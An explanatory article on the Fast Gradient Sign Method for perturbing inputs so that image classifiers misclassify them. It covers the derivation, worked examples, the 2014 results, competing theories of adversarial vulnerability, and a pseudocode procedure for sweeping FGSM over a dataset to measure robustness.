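# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: generating and collecting input perturbations that make a neural network misclassify

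## What a misclassifying perturbation is and how one can be searched for

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) finds small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method mainly on image classifiers, but it applies to any network that takes a list of numbers and has a usable gradient. The changes are often too slight for a person to see. Because the method needs only one gradient calculation per input, an analyst can run it over a whole dataset and save every change that causes a misclassification. Each saved change disproves, for one input, the claim that the network's answer stays the same under changes of that size.

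### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes the features of an input, which are numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. In MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, the features are the brightness values of 784 pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the labels are the ten digits. A neural network computes the label through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score (a "logit") per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

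A loss function turns the scores into a single number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label. The usual one, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose an image of a 3 gets a score of 2.0 for "3", 1.0 for "8" and 0.1 for "5", ignoring the other digits. The probability of "3" is then 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. If a change to the pixels moves the scores to 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, the loss rises to 0.77, but the network still answers "3". The image is misclassified only when the score for "8" passes the score for "3", for example at 1.6 and 1.3. A higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the analyst has to check the label separately. Gradient attacks still use the loss because it varies smoothly, while the label changes abruptly and has no useful gradient.

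The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each variable. Training holds the inputs fixed, computes the slope for each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss would change as each input feature, such as a pixel's brightness, increases. Backpropagation computes both sets of slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers. FGSM keeps only the signs of the input slopes and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

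### How large a change may be

A large enough change turns any image into any other, so a claim of robustness needs a limit. Write η for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to the features. Its L∞ norm is the largest single-feature change, ignoring sign:

‖η‖∞ = max over i of |ηᵢ|

The budget ε is the largest value this norm may take, so the allowed inputs fill a box around x that reaches ε in each direction along every feature. For images, the altered pixels must also stay within the valid brightness range.

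Brightening one MNIST pixel by 0.1 and brightening all 784 by 0.1 both give an L∞ norm of 0.1, but the Euclidean (L2) norm is 0.1 for the first change and 2.8 for the second. Changing every feature by the same amount therefore uses no more of an L∞ budget than changing one, and FGSM changes them all.

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the precision of the data when choosing ε. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. For MNIST they allow a much larger ε, 0.25, because each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. Both arguments assume that the correct label is the same for every input within ε of the original in each coordinate. If ε were large enough to turn a 3 into a real 8, a changed answer would not show that the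 network was wrong. People can check this assumption for images by looking at them, but for a table of laboratory values someone has to justify it from knowledge of the field.

### Robustness, counterexamples and noise tolerance

Let N(x) be the label that network N assigns to input x. The network is robust at x, with budget ε, if

for every η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε: N(x + η) = N(x).

A counterexample is a perturbation η that is within the budget and makes N(x + η) differ from N(x). Much of the literature calls the altered input x + η an "adversarial example".

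Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues (2023), in *UnbiasedNets*, state robustness in this form and also require that N classify the unperturbed x correctly. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead compare the new label with the network's original label, whether or not it was correct. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares it with the true label, so an input the network already misclassifies fails without any perturbation. The choice affects any count of counterexamples, because without the correctness condition an analyst may include a perturbation that corrected a mistake, or attribute to the perturbation an error the network already made. Here a counterexample always starts from a correctly classified input.

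Noise tolerance is the largest budget at which no perturbation changes the network's correct answers. For a single input, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls it the "local robustness radius" and reports an evaluation on 1,000 MNIST test images at a precision of 0.001. The standard way to compute it is binary search, which works because the box for a smaller budget lies inside the box for a larger one. A counterexample within a budget of 0.05 is also within 0.1, and a proof that none exists within 0.1 also covers 0.05. Each query tests one budget, and the result halves the remaining interval. If every query gets a definite answer, about ten of them narrow a range from 0 to 1 down to 0.001.

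A dataset's tolerance is the lowest tolerance of any correctly classified input in it, which can be far below that of most inputs. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) analysed a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from five genetic attributes. It used a model checker, a program that searches all states of a formal model, and found that noise of up to 11% changed none of the network's correct answers on the test set. Some inputs kept their label even at 50%. The noise was a whole-number percentage of each feature's own value, so it does not correspond to one absolute ε for all features. The 11% applies only to the 32 of 34 test samples that the network classified correctly, and does not guarantee the same tolerance for new patients.

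### What finding a counterexample settles

A network is robust at x only if no perturbation in the box makes it misclassify x. One misclassifying perturbation therefore proves that it isn't robust there, whether the perturbation came from a gradient, a solver or a guess. Anyone can verify the perturbation by checking its size, adding it to x and running the network once. The result also holds for any larger budget, but it doesn't show how the network behaves at other inputs.

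A search that finds no misclassifying perturbation doesn't prove that none exists unless it covered the whole box. Even if each pixel can only go up one grey level, down one, or stay the same, a greyscale image x of MNIST's size with no pure black or pure white pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, possible versions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the same objection to testing in safety-critical uses, where a test checks one particular input and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked.

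Random noise can fail to find misclassifying perturbations even when smaller ones exist. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, then searched for a close misclassified version of each training image. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel (a root mean square, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale) reduced the network's accuracy on the training set to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one and a half times as large, gave an error rate of 0%, and even noise of 0.3 gave only 4.3%. An analyst who tried only random noise would have concluded that the network was very robust. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise with a mean of zero has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so its effects mostly cancel, while a perturbation chosen from the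 gradient changes every feature in the direction that increases the loss.

A gradient search can also fail to find misclassifying perturbations that exist. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in networks trained on FGSM perturbations. Accuracy under FGSM can rise above accuracy on unperturbed inputs, while accuracy falls to nearly 0% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps and returns to the allowed region after each. Almost every input then has misclassifying perturbations nearby, but the one-step search misses them.

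### Two kinds of search

Gradient attacks use the slope of the loss (its gradient) to pick promising perturbations and then test them. They are fast, they handle large networks, and when they succeed the result is conclusive. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) defines as full access to the model's parameters and gradients. The definition from the US standards agency NIST (2025) also requires knowledge of the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the data counts as "gray-box". FGSM doesn't need the training data, only the architecture, the weights, a loss function and the correct label. According to NIST, an attacker who can only query the model (black-box access) can either estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns or compute perturbations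 on a substitute network and hope that they also work on the target.

Formal methods check the whole box at once. They translate the network's weights into exact mathematical constraints, so they need the weights too, and then try to determine whether any permitted η changes the label. De Palma and colleagues describe three possible outcomes: a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Given enough time, a complete solver always reaches one of the first two. But the problem is NP-hard and the worst-case running time grows exponentially, so users set time limits and give up completeness for the queries that exceed them. The tools are under active development, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams competing on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Even so, *Rethinking Evaluation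 Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* notes that hard cases often can't be solved within a reasonable computing budget. A timeout, like a failed gradient attack, doesn't settle whether a misclassifying perturbation exists.

### From a slow optimiser to a single step

NIST traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Szegedy's group and, independently, Battista Biggio's with finding an effective gradient-based way of generating them in 2013. Szegedy's group showed that deep image classifiers could also be misled. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image, in L2 norm, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the chosen label. They used L-BFGS,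 an optimiser that improves a candidate step by step from successive gradients, and reran it with different weights, looking for a small change that still produced the label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the search succeeded for every sample tried, on every network studied. The paper shows altered photographs of various subjects that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich" and that a viewer could hardly tell from the originals. Many of the perturbations also worked on networks with a different architecture or a different training set, so they were hard to dismiss as quirks of one training run.

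L-BFGS took a lot of computation because each image needed its own series of optimisations. The 2013 work had already suggested improving networks by training them on such inputs, but that meant generating new ones throughout training, which Goodfellow and colleagues judged impractical with L-BFGS. Their replacement, FGSM, fixes the size of the change in advance and makes it in one step, rather than searching for the smallest change that works.

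### What FGSM is for today

Researchers no longer regard FGSM as a strong attack. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on attack strength: a model that fails against it cannot count as robust, and one that withstands it still has to be tested against PGD, which is substantially stronger. The first conclusion holds only if the perturbation budget was reasonable. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends FGSM as a lightweight, easily interpreted baseline for teaching and benchmarks, and also names PGD as the stronger reference. Automated evaluations still use FGSM because it needs little compute, roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based test in its task and warns that it covers only one attack surface.

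FGSM is also used to test detectors of manipulated inputs. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) flags such inputs from the power consumption of the microcontroller running the network. In a test on 318,400 inputs, some unaltered and others altered by FGSM, PGD or a slower optimisation-based attack, it missed 40 of the altered ones. FGSM is the easiest of the three attacks to detect, so a test on FGSM alone would have been less demanding.

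The other major use of FGSM is in training, where an attack may have to run millions of times and taking only one step saves a lot of computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods of fast adversarial training, which use little compute to train a network on perturbed inputs generated against its current weights. Many of these methods are variants of FGSM and include it in their names. To measure how robust the resulting networks are, the paper uses PGD with up to 50 steps and two other strong attacks, but not FGSM.

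## Computing the perturbation in one gradient step

FGSM approximates the loss as a linear function of the input over the short distance that the budget allows. Under this approximation, the worst perturbation has a simple formula that requires only one gradient.

### Deriving the formula

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x with label y. Write g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, ∇x J(θ, x, y), so that gᵢ is the slope of the loss along feature i. Near x, adding a perturbation η changes the loss by roughly each slope times the change in its feature:

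J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the η that makes the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. The first term doesn't depend on η. Each ηᵢ appears in only one of the other terms, and the L∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can settle the features one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Where it is zero, the feature has no effect on the approximation and can stay as it is. The sign function expresses all three cases, since it returns 1, −1 or 0:

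η = ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues derive the method from a linear approximation of the loss. Under this approximation, the perturbation raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g.

The perturbation uses only the sign of each slope, so a feature with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10. The formula also does not account for how quickly the gradient changes inside the box. The step can therefore fail to cause a misclassification when the loss is strongly curved or nearly flat.

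### A four-feature example

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and no bias. Its score is the weighted sum of the features, and it returns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), whose correct class is A, the score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.7, so the classifier correctly returns A.

Raising the loss here means lowering the score. Features with positive weights have to go down and features with negative weights have to go up. With ε = 0.1:

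| Feature | Weight | Input | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The four effects add up to −0.8, which lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.1. The classifier now outputs B, so (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) is a counterexample. The weights' magnitudes add up to 8, so a budget of ε lowers the score by at most 8ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.7/8 = 0.0875, and any larger budget changes the output to B.

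Random changes of the same size are much less likely to flip the answer. If each of the four features moves up or down by 0.1 at random, there are 16 equally likely patterns, and only FGSM's flips the answer. The second most damaging pattern differs from it only in feature 2, which has the smallest weight. That pattern lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.1, so the answer is still A.

### Why the step is exact for logistic regression

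Logistic regression uses the same kind of score, s = w·x + b, and converts it into a probability for class A, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When A is correct, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the example the loss starts at 0.403, and its gradient is −0.332 times the weight vector, or (−0.66, 0.33, −1.00, 0.66). Its signs match the changes in the table.

The linear approximation gives a loss of 0.669 after the step. The true loss is higher, at 0.744, because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. Even so, no other perturbation in the box raises the loss more. The loss depends on the input only through the score and always rises as the score falls, so the perturbation that minimises the score also maximises the loss. The score is linear in the input, so the sign rule minimises it exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression.

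For this kind of model, if an FGSM step of size ε fails to change the prediction, that proves no perturbation within ε can change it. The noise tolerance of a single input is |s| divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so finding it doesn't require a binary search.

This guarantee does not hold even for a linear classifier once there are three or more classes. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the correct score down and every other score up in proportion to its current probability. For the image of a 3 with scores of 2.0 for "3", 1.0 for "8" and 0.1 for "5", the slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. The step therefore moves toward a mix of "8" and "5", and it can miss a misclassification that a step toward "8" alone would have found. For a linear model, testing each wrong class k separately solves this with little computation. The test applies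 the step ε sign(wₖ − w_y), where w_y holds the weights of the correct class, and checks whether the score for k overtakes the correct score. If none of these steps works, the classifier is robust at that input. With hidden layers, this test is no longer conclusive, because the best direction can change as the input moves.

### How small changes add up

The perturbation lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. With n features and a mean weight magnitude of m, the score falls by εmn, which is 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 in the example. The perturbation's L∞ norm is ε for any n, but the change in the score can grow in proportion to n. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a mean weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 7.84.

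Random changes of ±ε partly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude m, the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.28 in the MNIST case. The shift from the gradient step is √n times as large, here 28 times. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the input are much stronger.

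A large number of features n makes a model vulnerable only if the average weight magnitude m shrinks more slowly than n grows, because otherwise εmn does not increase. Suppose someone doubles the resolution of the images in both directions, and training spreads each old weight evenly over four new pixels. Then n is four times as large, m is a quarter of what it was, and εmn is unchanged.

### Which label, and which direction

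The label y in the formula can be either the true label or the one the network predicts for the unaltered input. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends the predicted label because the true label can cause "label leaking". In its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images much more accurately than unaltered photographs. A single step computed from the true label alters the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recognise the alteration and work out the label from it.

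For a correctly classified input, the two labels are the same and so are the two perturbations, so the choice of label can't change any counterexample in the sense used here. The choice matters for accuracy over a whole test set, which also includes inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Accuracy can rise above its unperturbed level only if the perturbation corrects some of those errors.

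The targeted version of FGSM aims for a chosen class t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it beside the ordinary one. The attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and steps down it:

η = −ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, t))

With two classes, the targeted step gives the same perturbation as the untargeted one, since moving away from one class means moving towards the other. With many classes, the target determines how serious the mistake is. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. It proposes targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which for a well-trained network is usually very different from the true class. A targeted step that leads to a third class misses its target but still produces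 a counterexample if the network's original answer was correct.

### Keeping the input valid

Adding ε to a pixel that is already white pushes it above the maximum brightness. The usual fix is clipping, which sets any feature outside its valid range to the nearest limit. Clipping is optional in the attack library CleverHans, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), so users have to check that it is switched on. Clipping never makes a change larger, so the result stays within the budget. For a two-class linear model, the clipped step still increases the loss as much as any allowed step can, because the budget and the valid range both limit each feature separately.

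Clipping weakens the attack. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and a black pixel with a negative slope can't get any darker, so its share of εmn is lost. A perturbation may flip the label before clipping but not afterwards, so the attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the clipped input.

Many networks rescale their inputs first, so ε and the limits must be in the rescaled units. If a network divides brightness by 0.25, a budget of 0.1 in the original image becomes 0.4 at the network's input. Without knowing the scale, a reader can tell little from ε about how visible the change is.

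### Other ways of measuring the change

The sign in FGSM comes from the L∞ budget, so a different budget leads to a different formula. If the limit is on the Euclidean (L2) length of η, the features share one allowance, and it pays to spend more of it where the slope is steep. The best perturbation then points along the gradient itself:

η = ε g / ‖g‖₂

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products gᵢηᵢ is at most ‖g‖₂ times ‖η‖₂, with equality only when the two vectors point the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to find the best L2 attack on a small linear network. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the method as "Fast Gradient L2".

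The same survey describes a variant that divides the gradient by its largest entry. The perturbation stays within the L∞ budget, but only the feature with the steepest gradient moves by the full ε. Another variant, "Fast Gradient Value", adds the raw gradient. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that it puts no limit on the change to any one pixel. The size of the perturbation depends on how steep the loss is, so it has to be measured before the result can be assigned to a budget.

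For laboratory values and other features with different units, one absolute ε makes little sense. Noise proportional to each feature is an alternative, and the leukaemia study FANNet measured its noise in this way. The limit on feature i becomes ε|xᵢ|. The derivation is the same as before, except that the box now has sides of different lengths:

ηᵢ = ε |xᵢ| sign(gᵢ)

The absolute value keeps negative features from moving the wrong way. A feature equal to zero can't move. Percentages also lose their meaning once preprocessing has subtracted the mean from each feature, so the analyst should apply the rule to the original measurements.

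Applied to the four-feature example, whose score starts at 0.7, the rules give different results:

| Rule | Perturbation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| Gradient scaled to a largest change of 0.1 | (−0.067, 0.033, −0.1, 0.067) | 0.10 |
| L2 step of length 0.2 | (−0.094, 0.047, −0.141, 0.094) | −0.15 |
| 10% of each feature | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.04, 0.05) | 0.33 |
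| 19% of each feature | (−0.095, 0.095, −0.076, 0.095) | −0.003 |

The L2 step has the same Euclidean length as the FGSM step and lowers the score further, but it changes the third feature by 0.141, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1. With proportional noise in whole percentages, the answer stays at A at 18% and flips at 19%.

### The results of 2014

In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a viewer. On GoogLeNet's rescaled inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the pictures with these confidence figures.

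The paper also reports error rates over whole test sets. Two of the networks use maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The radial basis function (RBF) network in the table responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
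| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The paper uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5. The ε of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and can't be compared directly with the 0.25 for MNIST.

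Logistic regression shows the mechanism most clearly. A model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% without perturbation. Its gradient always lies along the same weight vector, so before clipping, FGSM produces only two perturbations, one for all the 3s and its exact opposite for all the 7s. These raised the error rate to 99%, although a person would not see anything in them related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

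These figures are for undefended networks from 2014. The same paper also reports that training a network on FGSM perturbations considerably lowered its error under the attack.

### The claim that linearity is the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had blamed overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Designers choose components such as the ReLU because nearly linear functions are easy to train. When they use sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, they tune the network to keep the units mostly in the middle, where they are close to linear. A perturbation that does the most damage to a linear model should therefore also damage a network, and the error rates above were the first evidence that it does.

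"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a network's scores for the ten digit classes as ε varies along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The scores follow nearly straight segments, and the network misclassifies the image over long, unbroken ranges of ε. If the errors came from isolated pockets in a very irregular function, correct and wrong answers would alternate along the plot.

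The linear view may also explain why perturbations carry over from one network to another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation aimed at one will line up with the weights of the others. To test this, the paper gave inputs that fooled a maxout network to two simpler models. When both models were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The RBF network's lower rate fits the hypothesis, but it is still high for a model that is supposed to be the nonlinear exception, and the paper acknowledges that linearity doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

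The same paper reports evidence against two other hypotheses. The first was that a model which learns what real inputs look like would resist the attack, but a generative model with an error rate of 0.88% on unperturbed images misclassified 97.5% of the FGSM images. The second was that averaging many networks would cancel their individual quirks, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when FGSM attacked the whole ensemble.

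Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), later gave mathematical support for using a single step. They studied networks with random weights and d input features, with inputs scaled to length √d. They proved that, with high probability, the output and the gradient both have magnitude around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. With 10,000 features, the input has length 100, so the step is about 1% of that length, up to a constant factor. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of nonlinear functions.

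Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The proofs cover untrained networks and a step along the gradient itself, without the sign. They show that such networks are typically nearly linear, so the weakness can appear without overfitting, but they don't establish that training preserves this near-linearity.

### Evidence that linearity is not enough

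In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the networks were linear enough for one step to fool them on most images, but not for that step to find the worst perturbation. With a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, they attacked a normally trained network, aiming for the least likely class. One step left the network with 29.5% accuracy, and many small steps left it with 0.7%. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, the small steps could not have improved on the single step. A larger budget also helped FGSM very little, as its error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

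Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object to the linear theory because multi-step attacks succeed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, note that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. This is a serious problem for the claim that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples, since reducing linearity should then increase robustness.

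### Fragile features that really do predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues attribute these misclassifications to the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Some of these patterns are "non-robust", meaning that they predict well on ordinary inputs but a small perturbation can reverse them. On this view, a perturbation that changes the network's label from "dog" to "cat" adds a faint pattern that really does occur more often in pictures of cats.

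In their main test of this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class for it, and used a multi-step attack to perturb the image so that a standard network assigned it that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled images. Ordinary training data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

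The attack may also have slightly strengthened some visible features of the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment addresses this by assigning every image of one class the same new class, so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the shapes would have done worse than chance on the test set, but accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information that holds for real images.

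The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, the new network had 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images.

The experiments show that perturbations can work through predictive features, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which no network can learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from perturbations that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features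 are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

### Geometry and crowded representations

Other explanations start from the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed that the boundary between classes tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary, so it can lie very close to ordinary examples without causing errors. Other theorists argue that in a space with enough dimensions, any boundary must pass near most inputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that high dimension can't be the full explanation, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same data.

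Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class have an effective dimension of about 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension. This correlation fits the explanation, but robust training could also lower the sets' dimension as a side effect, and comparing networks can't distinguish between these possibilities.

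Stevinson and colleagues study how a network's internal representations can make it vulnerable. A layer often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that changing the evidence for one concept also affects others. In small networks built to have this overlap, they predicted the best perturbation from the overlaps alone. The perturbations found by a multi-step attack pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. Their evidence includes the finding that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition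 in ResNet18, a standard image network.

Several of these accounts are compatible with the linear one because they address a different question. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up for a given gradient. Fragile features and superposition are proposed explanations for why training produces a gradient whose direction is meaningless to people. Stevinson and colleagues' main test networks are linear, so the εmn argument fully applies to them. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity as a current explanation, alongside non-robust features and boundary geometry, and Salvatore and colleagues say researchers have reached no consensus.

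## Running FGSM over a dataset and recording the perturbations that work

An FGSM step gives one candidate perturbation for one input. To build a collection, an analyst computes a candidate for every input in a dataset, tries it at several budgets, and saves the perturbations that make the network misclassify. The mathematics is the same as for a single image, but the bookkeeping is difficult because a mistake in scaling or in the choice of inputs can fill the collection with perturbations that aren't evidence of a successful attack.

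### The procedure

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off the random and batch-dependent behaviour it has during training. Choose the budgets and the valid range of each feature, both in the units of the original data.
2. Classify every unaltered input and keep only those that the network gets right.
3. For each remaining input x, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x once, and store its sign, s.
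4. Go through the budgets in rising order. For each ε, add εs to x and clip the result to the valid range. If the altered inputs will end up as 8-bit image files, round them at this point too.
5. Classify the result. If the label is wrong, save the input's index, its true class, the new class, ε, and the perturbation actually applied, which is the altered input minus x.
6. Remove duplicates.
7. For each class, count the inputs that have at least one saved perturbation, and divide by the number of inputs tested in that class.

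In pseudocode, where label(x) is the class with the highest score:

```
records = []
for each (i, x, y) in dataset:
    if label(x) != y: skip this input
    s = sign(gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x)
    for eps in budgets, smallest first:
        x_new = clip(x + eps * s, low, high)
        eta   = x_new - x
        y_new = label(x_new)
        if y_new != y:
            add (i, y, y_new, eps, eta) to records

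remove records that repeat both x and eta

for each class c:
    tested[c]  = number of correctly classified inputs of class c
    flipped[c] = number of different inputs of class c in records
    rate[c]    = flipped[c] / tested[c]
```

The last loop counts inputs rather than records because an image that flips easily can produce a record at every budget. The rates by class are the starting point for measuring robustness bias. A list of the inputs that never flipped is also worth saving, since a stronger attack may still succeed on them.

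Duplicates arise when the dataset contains the same image twice, or when two budgets lead to the same altered image. On an 8-bit scale, for example, budgets of 0.010 and 0.011 equal 2.55 and 2.81 brightness levels, which both round to 3.

A recorded perturbation is only known to work on the weights it was tested on, so the collection should identify the exact version of the network, its preprocessing and the random seed.

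### What a sweep costs

The gradient in step 3 comes from the unaltered input, so its sign does not depend on ε, and one backward pass per input is enough for all budgets. A sweep of 20 budgets over 10,000 correctly classified images needs 10,000 backward passes and 200,000 forward passes, plus the 10,000 forward passes that produce the original labels and the losses. A script that calls a library's attack separately for each budget may recompute the gradient every time, which raises the number of backward passes to 200,000 without changing the result.

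An analyst who only wants the smallest budget that works for each image can stop raising ε for that image at the first wrong label. A 2020 tutorial from the German university HdM Stuttgart describes this version. If every image was first misclassified at the fifth of the 20 budgets, the sweep would need 50,000 forward passes instead of 200,000. The full sweep still shows whether the new class changes as ε grows, or whether the correct label comes back.

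### What the first successful budget means

The first budget that flips the network's prediction for an input is an upper bound on that input's noise tolerance. FGSM has found a counterexample of that size, but a smaller one may exist.

One reason is the spacing of the budgets. The linear classifier in the earlier four-feature example has a score of 0.7 − 8ε after an FGSM step, so its prediction changes just above ε = 0.0875. A sweep in steps of 0.05 gives 0.10, and a sweep in steps of 0.01 gives 0.09. The analyst can make this error as small as needed by using finer steps.

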